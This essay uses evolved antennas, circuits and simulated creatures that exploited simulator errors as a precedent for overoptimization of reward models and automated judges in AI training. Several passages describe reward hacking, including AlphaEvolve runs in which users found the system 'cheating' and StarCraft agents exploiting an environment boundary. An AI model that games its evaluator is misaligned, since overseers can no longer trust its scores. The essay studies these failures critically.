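# Simulator exploitation in evolved engineering designs as a precedent for proxy overoptimization in AI

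## What it means for a design to exploit its evaluator

Engineers and AI developers often have a computer search for a good design by trying many candidates and keeping the best scorers. The score usually comes from a stand-in for the real test, which is impractical to run on every candidate. A candidate exploits its evaluator when it scores well only because of an error in the stand-in. Engineers have seen this for decades in antennas, circuits and simulated robots. AI researchers cite these cases as a warning about language models, which developers now train against scores from other models.

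In an invented example, a team needs a small antenna for a radio receiver and lets an algorithm bend a wire into thousands of shapes. For each shape, a program computes the gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates the signal in the wanted direction. The shape with the highest computed gain, a tangle of wire, reaches 9 decibels, well above the target of 6. When the team builds it, they measure only 2. The program is wrong because it treats each stretch of wire as a thin line far from its neighbours. That approximation works for ordinary antennas but fails where two stretches nearly touch, as they do in eleven places on the winning shape.

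### How the search works

The team used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a population of, say, a hundred random wire shapes, each stored as a list of numbers giving the position of every bend. The algorithm scores all hundred, keeps the best twenty, and refills the population with altered copies of the survivors, made by shifting a bend, lengthening a segment, or joining the first half of one shape to the second half of another. It repeats this cycle for hundreds of rounds, called generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Similarly, a researcher writes the wanted trait into a fitness function, the formula that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score. The fitness function is the only part of the selection step that represents what the researcher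 wants.

A solver, or simulator, is a program that computes how a physical design would behave. An antenna solver typically divides the wire into short pieces, computes the current in each from the equations of electromagnetism, and adds up the field that those currents radiate. Every solver simplifies, either because an exact computation would take too long or because nobody knows every property of the finished object, down to the solder joints.

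Engineers accept the simplifications because building and testing every design would take too long. Evolving a hundred antenna shapes per generation for two hundred generations produces 20,000 designs. Building and measuring one a day would take about 55 years, while a solver that takes one second per shape finishes in under six hours. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives similar reasons for evolving robot controllers in simulation, since real trials are slow, tedious and expensive, and a bad controller can damage the robot or anything near it. Where even the solver is too slow, engineers search against a surrogate model trained to imitate the solver or the experiment.

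Developers of language models face the same shortage. They want answers that people would judge good on careful reading, but people cannot carefully read every answer a model produces in training. So developers ask people to compare a limited number of answer pairs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair people will prefer. Its output serves as the score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An automated judge can serve the same purpose as a reward model. It is a language model given written instructions to grade answers, often without special training.

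### The terms

The evaluator is whatever scores candidates, such as a solver, a surrogate, a reward model, a judge, a software test suite or a laboratory measurement. The ground truth is the quality people want, as a trustworthy check would measure it. A proxy is a score that stands in for the ground truth during the search.

In research on reward models, the ground truth is sometimes a stand-in too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters because collecting enough human labels would cost too much. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out a further gap, between the answers raters pick and what people intend.

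A candidate exploits its evaluator when it scores well because the evaluator is wrong about it. A misspecified objective is a different fault, in which the score is accurate but measures the wrong thing or omits a requirement. Suppose the solver had been right about the 9 decibels, but nobody had told the algorithm that the antenna must fit inside a case. The team would have an excellent antenna that it could not use, and better physics in the solver would not have helped. The line between the two faults can blur. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws a nearly parallel distinction between flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment, and one of its cases shows that the classification can depend on the repair. Agents in a StarCraft combat exercise learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over the fighting and won.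 The designers changed the boundary, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had added a penalty for leaving, the paper would have classified it as a flaw in the objective.

The reality gap is the difference between how a design behaves in the solver and how it behaves when built. For the invented antenna, the gap is 7 decibels. Nearly every built design has a reality gap, and much of it is ordinary inaccuracy that would affect any design. A design exploits its evaluator when the gap accounts for its high score.

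Overoptimization is the stage of a search when the proxy score still rises but the ground truth falls. Gao and colleagues use the word this way for reward models and other learned evaluators. A search can exploit its evaluator without reaching that stage. For example, if the computed gain of the best antenna rises from 1 to 9 decibels over the generations while its true gain rises only from 1 to 2, the score is badly inflated, but the antennas are still getting better.

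A design can exploit its evaluator without intent. The tangle of wire cannot represent the solver or want to fool it. A shape with nearly touching stretches happened to score high, so the algorithm filled the next generation with copies of it. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution works without foresight or intentionality, and Dharna and colleagues call optimization in general "agnostic to human intent". Best-of-n sampling shows this most clearly. It does not change the model, so the model cannot have learned from the score to deceive anyone, yet the highest-scoring answer can still be one that the reward model overrates. Whether a system has intent, or something like it, becomes an open question only when the system can represent its evaluator and act on that representation. Gao and colleagues did not expect such effects in their own results because they judged the models of 2022 too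 weak, but they warned that their measured trends might break down once models became capable of them.

### The argument from precedent

Writers who cite the engineering history as a warning about AI rarely spell out the steps that connect the two. The full argument is as follows.

1. An evaluator agrees with the ground truth on the candidates where somebody checked it, and errs on some others.
2. Search selects on score alone, so it selects favourable errors along with real quality.
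3. The errors are largest where people tested the evaluator least, and search goes there.
4. More search makes this worse, until true quality falls.

Conclusion: search against reward models and automated judges will exploit them in the same way.

Two candidates are enough to show the second premise. Suppose one antenna has a true gain of 5 decibels and a computed gain of 5, and another has a true gain of 4 and a computed gain of 7. The second becomes the parent because its computed gain is higher. With many candidates, the same comparison happens thousands of times, and each time an overrated design has an advantage that its true gain doesn't justify.

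The third premise combines two claims, and either can be false on its own. The evaluator might have large errors in regions the search never enters, or the search might move far from the tested candidates without encountering larger errors. The fourth premise also makes two claims, that the gap between score and true quality widens and that true quality eventually declines. The decline does not follow from the second premise. Gao and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. Under fairly mild assumptions (true quality is normally distributed, and the noise is either normal or tightly bounded), harder selection yields less true quality than the score indicates, but true quality keeps rising. A decline must therefore have another cause. For their own reward models, Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that optimized answers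 fall outside the range of the training examples, where the link between proxy and true quality weakens. If they are right, the decline in premise 4 depends on premise 3.

None of the four premises mentions antennas, so how much the engineering precedent can prove depends on what supports them. If they hold for evaluators in general, as a matter of statistics, the conclusion follows from them and the engineering cases are illustrations. If they are generalizations from experience, the cases are part of the evidence, and their weight depends on how much a solver resembles a reward model. A solver rests on physical law and goes wrong where its approximations break, often in places its makers could have listed beforehand. A reward model has only its examples, and nobody can list in advance where its approximations will break. This difference seems to make the reward model more exposed to exploitation,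 though the engineering record alone cannot settle the question. The word "will" in the conclusion is also too strong for the premises as they stand, because they give no scale for the errors. A short search against a good evaluator might pick up errors too small to matter.

### Who has drawn the comparison

In the discussion section of their collection of surprises from evolutionary computing, Lehman and colleagues connect the cases of misspecified fitness functions to AI safety researchers' worry that sensible-looking reward functions can produce perverse results when optimized. Gao and colleagues describe the overoptimization of reward models as a special case of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its point, and they cite the Lehman collection among the earlier evidence for it. This citation is a single sentence in their review of related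 work. It indicates that they saw a resemblance but is not further evidence for it, and their own case rests on their experiments.

In his 2019 chapter, Lehman draws the most explicit analogy, comparing the relation between simulations and reality to that between proxy fitness measures and ground-truth fitness. He also notes that a reward model trained to predict human preferences resembles the surrogate models that evolutionary researchers already used. Dharna and colleagues, who present their paper as a sequel to the Lehman collection, extend the list of exploited evaluators from physics engines to language models that grade other models' output. Because similar exploits recur under different methods, they conclude that the problem is not specific to one optimization algorithm. These sources are not fully independent, since Lehman co-wrote the original collection and the sequel as well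 as writing the 2019 chapter, and Jeff Clune co-wrote the collection and the sequel.

One later case links the two sides of the analogy and supports it better than the citations do. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then evolved a player entirely inside the imitation. In early runs the player found a way of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting, which would not work in the real game. Because the search was evolutionary and the simulator was a learned model, the step from solver to learned evaluator does not depend on analogy alone. Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation was similar to premise 3, that such a player usually reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

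Systems that combine evolution with language models provide further cases. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes reward hacking, the AI field's usual name for gaming a score, as a frequent failure, even after a second agent had screened each set-up for known loopholes. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a problem specific to evolutionary search, in which one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, and its descendants then take over the population. In best-of-n sampling, an overrated answer has no descendants, so it leads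 to only one bad pick.

The conclusion is sometimes stated more strongly than this evidence supports. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, claims that optimization pressure will eventually exploit any proxy used as a reward. It bases this on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An adage is not enough to support a claim about every proxy, and the survey does not specify how much pressure this would take.

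Outright scepticism about the comparison between evolved designs and AI is hard to find. Lehman comes closest. He observes that when practitioners of evolutionary computing see an absurd result, they usually repair the fitness function and run the search again, and in a simulation they lose little more than time. He also leaves open whether evolutionary methods raise the same safety problems as mainstream machine learning, since they do not follow gradients and some do not optimize a fixed objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a test suite and manipulating the environment in which the tests run, and advises against pooling them into one rate. A precedent for one of these mechanisms may therefore not be a precedent for the others.

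No one knows how often the engineering failures happened, either. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for surprising stories and chose 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so it can show that such failures happen but not how often. Published work also underreports them, because researchers tend to fix these failures before publication and leave them out. The collection's organizers suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common such surprises are.

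The disagreement that matters most for AI is whether developers can rely on iteration, fixing each exploit as they find it. Dharna and colleagues doubt that this scales, arguing that retraining a model after each new exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting weaknesses nobody has foreseen. The practitioners Lehman describes could rely on iteration because it is obvious on video that a falling tower isn't walking, even if it scores as a fast walker. Exploits of a reward model may be harder to spot, since a wrong answer that it overrates may look like a good one.

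## What is documented about evolved antennas and circuits

Showing that an evolved design exploited its solver requires identifying the design, giving the solver's result for it, and giving a measurement or second computation that contradicts that result. There is little evidence that meets this standard. Five works by engineers who evolved antennas or circuits in simulation describe seven evolved antennas that were built. Six of these have published measurements, and all six worked roughly as computed. The same works describe several suspected exploits, but none of the antenna cases includes all three items. The best evidence of failure concerns circuits.

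The fullest account is Linden's (1997) MIT doctoral thesis, *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*. He used genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to design wire antennas in a solver called NEC2, and he built and measured five of the designs. An appendix lists the conditions under which the solver gives wrong results, so a reader can judge whether a design relied on an error.

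### How NEC2 works and where it fails

NEC2 is the second version of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its input is a list of straight wires with their endpoints and thicknesses. Like the antenna solvers described earlier, it finds the current in each short segment of wire and adds up the resulting fields. A signal at the feed point, where the cable joins the antenna, drives the current. Because the current in each segment affects all the others, the program writes one equation per segment and solves them together. Each equation requires the field at a single point in the middle of the segment to be what a metal wire would allow. In 1997, simulating an antenna with fewer than 100 segments took under 20 seconds.

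NEC2 also assumes that wires are thin, so it ignores any variation in the current around the wire's circumference. Linden collected the resulting rules from earlier studies:

- A segment should be no longer than a tenth of the wavelength.
- A segment should be more than twice as long as the wire's radius for 1% accuracy, and more than half the radius for reasonable results.
- Problems can begin when segments are shorter than 1/250 of the wavelength, and the method itself degenerates at about 1/1000.
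- Wires connect only where the ends of their segments meet. If two wires cross anywhere else, NEC2 treats them as separate, although real metal would touch.
- Large errors can arise when the evaluation point of one segment lies inside another wire. Crossing wires can cause this, and so can a very sharp joint, where two wires run almost side by side before they part.
- Parallel wires that lie close together should have identical segments.

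Dividing simulated wires into shorter segments to improve accuracy can eventually reduce it, because the segments become too short for the thin-wire assumption to hold.

Engineers accept these limits because selection needs only a ranking. When an accurate solver is too slow, Linden recommends a faster, cruder one, as long as it still separates good designs from poor ones. This works only if the solver's errors are similar for all designs. Linden also warns that a search with a poor encoding (the scheme that turns a list of numbers into a shape) can easily violate the solver's assumptions and reach "designs that simulate well but are not physically feasible". He recommends an encoding that cannot produce shapes violating those assumptions or, failing that, a penalty in the score.

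### Five antennas, computed and measured

The table compares NEC2's results with measurements of the five antennas Linden built. Gain is in decibels, and a difference of 3 decibels is a factor of two in power.

| Antenna | Goal of the search | Computed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded monopole | Even coverage of the sky | Varies by under 1.25 dB | Varies by under 4 dB over nearly the whole sky |
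| Long Yagi | High gain at one frequency | 17.6 dB | 17.0 dB |
| Feed for the Arecibo telescope | Little radiation to the sides | Side radiation at least 25 dB below the main beam | 23 to 28 dB below |
| Six-wire crooked antenna | Even coverage, circular polarization | Varies by about 5 dB | Close match, at a frequency 3% lower |
| Seven-wire crooked antenna | Even coverage, circular polarization | Varies by about 4 dB | Varies by about 6 dB |

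The loaded monopole is an upright wire with a folded piece attached, standing on a metal plate. In his abstract, Linden reports an average gain variation of 0.4 decibels, "confirmed by measurement". That figure is an average distance from the mean, but the measurement in the body of the thesis is the gain difference between the strongest and weakest directions, which is about three times the computed difference.

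He attributes the ripples in the measured pattern to signal reflected from the edges of the plate, which was 1.2 metres square in the test chamber but infinite in the NEC2 model. To check this, he simulated a crooked-wire antenna over a plate of the real size. The simulated ripples had their peaks and valleys in the right places but were larger than the measured ones. That simulation took more than 24 hours, and a search that needs 4,000 simulations would have taken about 11 years, so he kept the infinite plate.

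The ripple is a mismatch between simulation and reality, but there is little reason to call it exploitation. Reflections from the plate's edges would disturb any antenna on it, including a human-designed one, and they explain none of the evolved antennas' advantage over other antennas.

The thesis offers a better test for the Yagi, a row of parallel rods like an old rooftop television aerial. Linden built a conventional Yagi of the same length and measured both. For the conventional antenna, NEC2 predicted a gain of 17.0 decibels at the design frequency, and the best measured gain was 16.2. For the evolved antenna, the predicted gain was 17.6 and the measured gain was 17.0. If the search had exploited NEC2, the evolved antenna should have lost more gain than the conventional one. It lost 0.6 decibels against 0.8, which is no real difference given an uncertainty of about 0.3 decibels in the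 comparison. The evolved antenna's measured advantage of 0.8 decibels is real, though a little below the "about 1 dB" in the abstract.

NEC2 also correctly predicted this antenna's main weakness. The search had scored the antenna only at 432 megahertz, and in simulation its gain fell sharply to 6.4 decibels at 440 megahertz. On the test range, the gain also dropped sharply just above the design frequency.

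The Arecibo feed did less well. It had to collect signals from the telescope's dish while rejecting interference from nearby radio and television towers, so the main requirement was that radiation to the sides and back be at least 25 decibels below the main beam. In the plane that Linden measured, NEC2 predicted that the feed would meet this requirement at every frequency from 223 to 243 megahertz, the most important part of the band. A one-sixth scale model missed it by 1 or 2 decibels at five of the thirteen frequencies measured in that range. The largest gap between computed and measured values there was about 5 decibels. Some errors made the feed look worse than it was. At the top of the full band, NEC2 predicted far more signal reflection at the feed point than the scale model showed.

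The crooked-wire antennas most closely resemble the tangle of wire in the invented example from the first section. The search could place the joints anywhere in a cube half a wavelength wide, and the shapes look haphazard. Linden also simulated more than 360,000 random seven-wire shapes to see how rare good ones were. In NEC2, the gain of the seven-wire antenna he built strayed from its mean by about 0.5 decibels on average, compared with about 4 decibels for a typical random shape. The measured gain varied over a range of 6 decibels instead of the 4 that NEC2 predicted, but this takes away only a small part of the antenna's advantage over random shapes.

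This antenna also came very close to breaking one of the solver's rules. In the coordinates Linden prints, the fourth and fifth wires meet at an angle of about 10 degrees. With the number of segments he used, the evaluation point nearest the joint on each wire lies just over 1 millimetre from the centre line of the other wire. The wires have a radius of 1 millimetre, so these points sit almost exactly on the surface of the neighbouring wire, where NEC2 becomes unreliable. The antenna still worked, so one sharp joint in a seven-wire antenna apparently did too little harm to matter, although measuring the whole antenna cannot show how large the error at the joint was.

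These results come from fairly light search, because Linden built designs from early in the project. The seven-wire antenna he built scored about 330, where lower is better, and later searches reached 223 and 185. The loaded monopole he built scored 30.9, and a later one reached 10.6. If stronger selection collects more solver error, as the fourth premise of the argument holds, that error should have appeared in the later designs, but the measurements cover the earlier ones.

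### The satellite antennas

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two more evolved antennas, which a NASA group built for a mission of three small satellites. The group evolved them using NEC4, a later version of the same code. The antennas needed a gain of at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, and very little reflection at the feed point.

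In one of its two searches, the group guarded against simulation error and manufacturing error. They scored each design several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. They also set the target gain at 0.5 decibels to leave some room for simulation error. In both searches, the group assumed an infinite metal plate, as Linden had. Before building anything, they simulated the best designs again on a plate with the shape and size of the satellite's top, which could have exposed a design whose score depended on the infinite plate.

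Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each search and published measurements for one, ST5-3-10, which they describe as fully compliant with the mission's requirements. The measured gain supports this, but the measured reflection was slightly above the limit. They attribute the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the reflection would fall within the limit after proper matching. Still, the antenna, which has an odd branching shape and was evolved entirely in a solver, performed close to its computed values in a test chamber. The paper appeared before the mission flew.

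### Scores that Linden did not believe

The thesis also contains the closest example in these works to an exploited antenna solver. For a few preliminary runs, Linden let the search grow antennas as branching trees, with wires sprouting from other wires in almost any direction. The antennas were meant to serve as the Arecibo feed, with requirements that included a beam 60 degrees wide. The thesis pictures two of the results, with peak gains of 20.7 decibels in one plane and 17.6 in another. Linden calls these gains "in all likelihood false". The wires almost certainly touched one another away from the ends of their segments, which NEC2 cannot handle.

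A rough calculation supports him. An antenna that spreads all its power evenly over a cone 60 degrees wide has a gain of about 12 decibels, because the cone covers about one fifteenth of the sphere. If the tree antennas had beams as wide as the search intended, they would have to radiate about eight times the power available to them to reach a gain of 20.7 decibels. Linden's Yagi for the same job had a computed gain of 10.4 to 11.0 decibels.

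It is less clear whether the false gain helped these designs get selected. Linden lists beam width, low radiation to the sides and linear polarization as the goals of the search, but not gain. He also says that this kind of violation usually preserves the shape of a computed pattern even when the overall level is wrong. If gain was not part of the score, the false reading did not cause the tree antennas to be selected, and they do not meet the definition of evaluator exploitation. If he kept the gain term he had used for the Yagi feed, they probably do. He built neither antenna, and he reports no run in a second solver.

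In another experiment, on flat antennas made of freely connected wires, he guarded against the problem by leaving out any wire that crossed an earlier one. Crossing wires could make NEC2 report no gain or a falsely high gain.

The long Yagis had a different problem, and in their case the score was certainly gain. NEC2 can treat wires as perfect conductors, which lets a small simulated antenna hold very strong fields close to itself without losing any energy. These fields let it concentrate its signal far more than its size should allow, an effect called supergain. Real metal has resistance, so beyond a certain point the fields die out and the gain disappears. Linden reports that a search for gain alone would produce Yagis with extremely low electrical impedance at the feed point, which he took as a sign of supergain that no real antenna could reach. He added a penalty to the score for a poor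 match with the cable, and the search then produced the Yagi that passed its measurements.

This episode fits the precedent better than the tree antennas do, since the solver's idealization would have inflated the number the search was maximizing. But he gives no gain for the suspect designs and built none of them. The rule of thumb for spotting supergain also cannot show whether their gains were real, because some supergain is achievable and the rule does not indicate how much. It puts the limit for his long Yagi at about 10 decibels, but that antenna measured 17.

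To save simulations, Linden fitted a regression, a simple formula, to the scores of recent designs and used it to predict the score of each new one. He ran NEC2 only on designs whose predicted scores were good enough to make them parents. Designs with phenomenal predicted scores often "failed miserably" in NEC2. He attributes this to extrapolation, since these designs lay outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. The method still cut the number of simulations by about 25%, because no design became a parent until NEC2 had scored it.

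Here one evaluator clearly contradicted another, and the one that failed was a model fitted to examples, so this is the part of the thesis most like a reward model. The account is only a general remark, with no individual design or pair of scores.

### Gains that nobody measured

Some published improvements appear only in the solver's results. Lohn, Kraus and colleagues returned to the Arecibo feed in a later NASA study, *Evolutionary Optimization of Yagi-Uda Antennas*. They ran 13 searches, each with a population of 6,000 designs over 100 generations. Each search therefore covered up to 600,000 designs, compared with a few thousand to some tens of thousands in most of Linden's. They computed each design at three frequencies, with every segment fixed at a tenth of the wavelength at the middle frequency. That is the longest segment the rules allow, so the segments were slightly too long at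 the highest frequency, where the wavelength is shorter.

Lohn and colleagues report that their best antenna beat Linden's by at least 7.8% in gain. The percentage compares each antenna's lowest gain across the three frequencies, 11.15 decibels against 10.34. Decibels are logarithmic, so a percentage of a decibel figure has no physical meaning. The difference is 0.8 decibels, or about 20% more power in the main direction. Both gains are computed, and Lohn and colleagues do not report building their antenna. NEC2 had overstated the gain of Linden's long Yagis by 0.6 to 0.8 decibels, so solver error could account for an advantage of this size. The advantage might still be real, since errors that affect both antennas equally would cancel.

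A simpler explanation for the advantage than solver error is that Lohn and colleagues left out the most important requirement for the feed, weak radiation to the sides and back, which Linden had included in his score. They argued that an antenna that sends more power forward must send less elsewhere. At the middle frequency, before they added the metal plate, their best antenna radiated only about 7.5 decibels less in its strongest unwanted direction than in its main beam, while the requirement was 25. They give no figure with the plate in place. Linden had estimated that his feed had about 1 decibel less gain than a Yagi optimized for gain alone, so his suppression of radiation to the sides and back could account for the whole 0.8 decibel advantage. In that case the objective was misspecified, and a measurement would probably have confirmed the higher gain even though the antenna might still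 have been a poor feed.

*Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna* (Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues, 2007) reports another computed result. The researchers evolved a straight antenna with small coils and capacitors inserted along it, using a population of about 240,000 designs and the NEC4 solver. The best design had a computed gain of 12.43 decibels at its target frequency, compared with 12 decibels for a commercial antenna of the same length. The researchers had estimated the practical maximum for such an antenna at 12.406 decibels.

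The score is 0.02 decibels above the estimated maximum, which warrants a closer look, but the estimate is approximate and so small an excess proves nothing. The sample solver input that Koza and colleagues print describes a coil with no resistance. Real coils turn some of the signal into heat, so a built version would probably have a lower gain. The comparison with the commercial antenna is also uneven, because it sets a simulated peak at one frequency against a product's specification for a whole band. At the edges of that band, the evolved design drops to 11.39 and 10.34 decibels. Koza and colleagues acknowledge that the product's data sheet allows no direct comparison across the band. None of this is evidence that the evolved design exploited the simulator.

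### Circuits evolved in SPICE

SPICE simulates circuits, much as NEC2 simulates wire antennas. Its input is a list of components and the points where they connect. At every connection point, the total current flowing in must equal the total current flowing out, and each component has a formula that links the current through it to the voltages at its terminals. SPICE searches for the voltages that satisfy all these equations. When a signal changes over time, it repeats the search in small time steps.

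The weak point of a circuit simulator is its formula for the transistor. Engineers fit the formula's constants to measurements of real transistors at ordinary voltages and currents. Outside that range the formula still returns a number, but effects that it leaves out may dominate in the real device. For example, a simple model will simulate a tiny transistor carrying a current that would burn out a real one. Human designers rarely notice these errors because they keep their transistors within the ordinary range, but a search that connects components at random is not limited to that range.

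Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a chip with eight transistors and 24 switches between them, where each setting of the switches makes a different circuit (*Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*). They used the circuit simulator SPICE to evolve a setting whose output current would trace a bell curve as the input voltage rose, then loaded the solutions onto the chip. Several solutions met the specification in SPICE, but "only a fraction of these proved valid" in hardware. The abstract does not give the fraction.

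In several simulated runs, the search rediscovered a circuit that a person had designed. In others it found variants that differed from the human design by two to four switches and that no designer would draw. In one of these, the gates of three transistors connect to nothing. A gate is the terminal whose voltage controls the transistor, so leaving it unconnected normally makes no sense. But an open switch on the chip still leaks slightly, through a resistance of millions or billions of ohms, and the leak is enough to set the gate's voltage. Stoica and colleagues attribute the unusual circuits to these imperfect switches.

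Such a circuit depends on a resistance that designers usually ignore. If SPICE models the leak inaccurately, the gate will settle at a different voltage and the curve will change. This is a likely cause of failure on the chip, although the abstract does not tie the failures to any particular kind of circuit. Differences between individual chips could also explain the failures, but that seems less likely because circuits that the group evolved directly on the hardware kept working on other chips.

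There may be few other tests of this kind from the period. Stoica and colleagues note that two earlier groups had evolved analog circuits only in simulation, as a proof of concept, without concern for building them. They add that no programmable analog chip at the time could have run those designs. Without a physical test, those circuits cannot be counted as failures or successes.

### How the cases grade

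The table applies the standard from the start of this section to every case in which the engineers reported or suspected false scores.

| Case | Design and solver result | Contradicting check |
|---|---|---|
| Tree antennas (Linden) | Two designs, with peak gains of 20.7 and 17.6 dB | None beyond Linden's own judgement |
| Low-impedance Yagis (Linden) | A general remark | None |
| Regression predictions (Linden) | A general remark about many designs | NEC2 gave far worse scores |
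| Transistor circuits (Stoica and colleagues) | A group of solutions that met the specification in SPICE | Most failed or only some worked on the chip; no number in the abstract |

The circuits are the strongest evidence of simulator exploitation, because the designs were selected for their solver scores and a physical device then contradicted the solver. The regression comes next, since there was a real check but the details are missing. The tree antennas are documented in detail but were not checked. The Yagis have neither details nor a check, though Linden's diagnosis is plausible.

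By contrast, Linden built five evolved antennas and the NASA group built two. Six of the seven have published measurements, and none of those six failed in the way the invented antenna did. Their shortfalls were mostly a few decibels or less, and some had known causes that would have affected any antenna.

This record of six successes and no failures does not show that solver exploitation is rare, because engineers choose what to build. Linden recognized the tree antennas as invalid and did not have one prototyped, so the most suspicious designs were not measured. The antennas he did build came from encodings that restricted their shape, and the Yagis also had a penalty against supergain. The NASA group simulated its candidates again on a realistic plate before building any. The measured designs had therefore already passed an expert's inspection, and they are weak evidence of what an unsupervised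 search would have produced.

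## Solver errors, incomplete specifications and physical quirks

Most of the famous stories about evolved designs come from outside antenna engineering, and people often tell them as if they were all alike. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that a circuit meant to produce a steady signal "cheated" by picking up the hum of a nearby computer. Lehman and colleagues describe as cheating both simulated swimmers that gained speed from an arithmetic error and a tower that scored as a jumper by toppling over in a simulator that worked properly. They put these two cases under different headings, but the word "cheat" alone does not distinguish them.

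The stories involve three different faults, which can be separated by imagining the evaluator replaced with a perfect measurement of the same quantity on the same object.

- In a solver error, the score collapses, because the solver had computed it wrongly.
- With an incomplete specification, the score holds up but the design is still useless, because nobody wrote down something it needed.
- With a physical quirk, the score holds up for the object that the team tested, but falls for another object of the same type or under other conditions.

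Of the three, only a solver error is evaluator exploitation as defined earlier. An incomplete specification is a kind of misspecified objective. A physical quirk is a case of overfitting, in which the search fits the design to accidental features of the particular object on which the team tested it.

### Solver errors

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) set out to evolve a program that stops landing aircraft. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. The aircraft weigh 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. They must stop within 335 metres, the force in the cable must stay below 360 kilonewtons, and the pilot's deceleration must not exceed 2.8 times gravity. A simulator computes each landing, and each candidate program receives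 penalty points for the limits it breaks.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, where the following was happening:

1. A program called for an enormous braking force.
2. The force was larger than the biggest number the simulator could store, so the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer after 99,999.
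3. Zero force meant no load on the cable, the hook or the pilot.
4. The program received a perfect score.

That score contradicts basic physics. The most energetic landings carry 88.1 million joules, and absorbing that much energy within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. Most of the 400 programs that Feldt analysed in 1999 failed in more ordinary ways on light, fast aircraft, often by slightly exceeding the deceleration limit.

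Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and some of his swimmers gained energy from an error in the simulated physics. The simulator advanced time in small steps, at first with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. In the textbook case of a weight swinging on a spring, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², where h is the length of the step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. If hω is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the weight swings 30 times faster, the energy grows by 9% at every step, and after 100 steps it is more than 5,000 times its starting value.

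Sims's simulator was adequate for ordinary swimming, but some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated error pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, another bug let a creature shoot into the air by knocking two of its own corners together in a certain way. After he fixed these errors, the search produced creatures that moved without breaking the laws of physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video of "bloopers" from the project that includes unexpected methods of cheating. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of his work, also reports deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines.

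Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that adjusted its time step to save computation. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells because it estimated that they were more stable. The search arrived at robots with only a few cells, whose time steps were so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out with an upward force. This added energy that the robots' muscles had not produced, and the robots vibrated and slid quickly across the floor.

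In this case, the test's accuracy depended on the number of cells, which the search controlled. Cheney and colleagues repaired the simulator by shortening the time step and damping contact with the ground. They also raised the minimum robot size, which excludes the bodies on which the physics was most wrong but does not correct it. Linden's advice to choose an encoding that cannot produce invalid antennas works the same way.

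### Incomplete specifications

Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as designs that another optimization method had identified as probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, but the system met every formal requirement because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

A stricter optical model might have lowered the lens's score. If glass absorbed only 0.2% of the light in each centimetre, less than 2% would get through 20 metres, so a score that ignored absorption would also contain a solver error. But the lens would have been unusable even with perfectly clear glass, so correcting the physics alone would not have fixed the search.

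A specification can also remain incomplete after it is revised. Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The new winners had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over so that the foot swung high into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as high as before. The simulator computed the fall correctly, and the score accurately measured how high the foot went.

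### Carbon atoms at a single point

William Punch worked with physicists searching for new low-energy arrangements of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. A genetic algorithm scored each arrangement by its energy under the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. It returned arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case.

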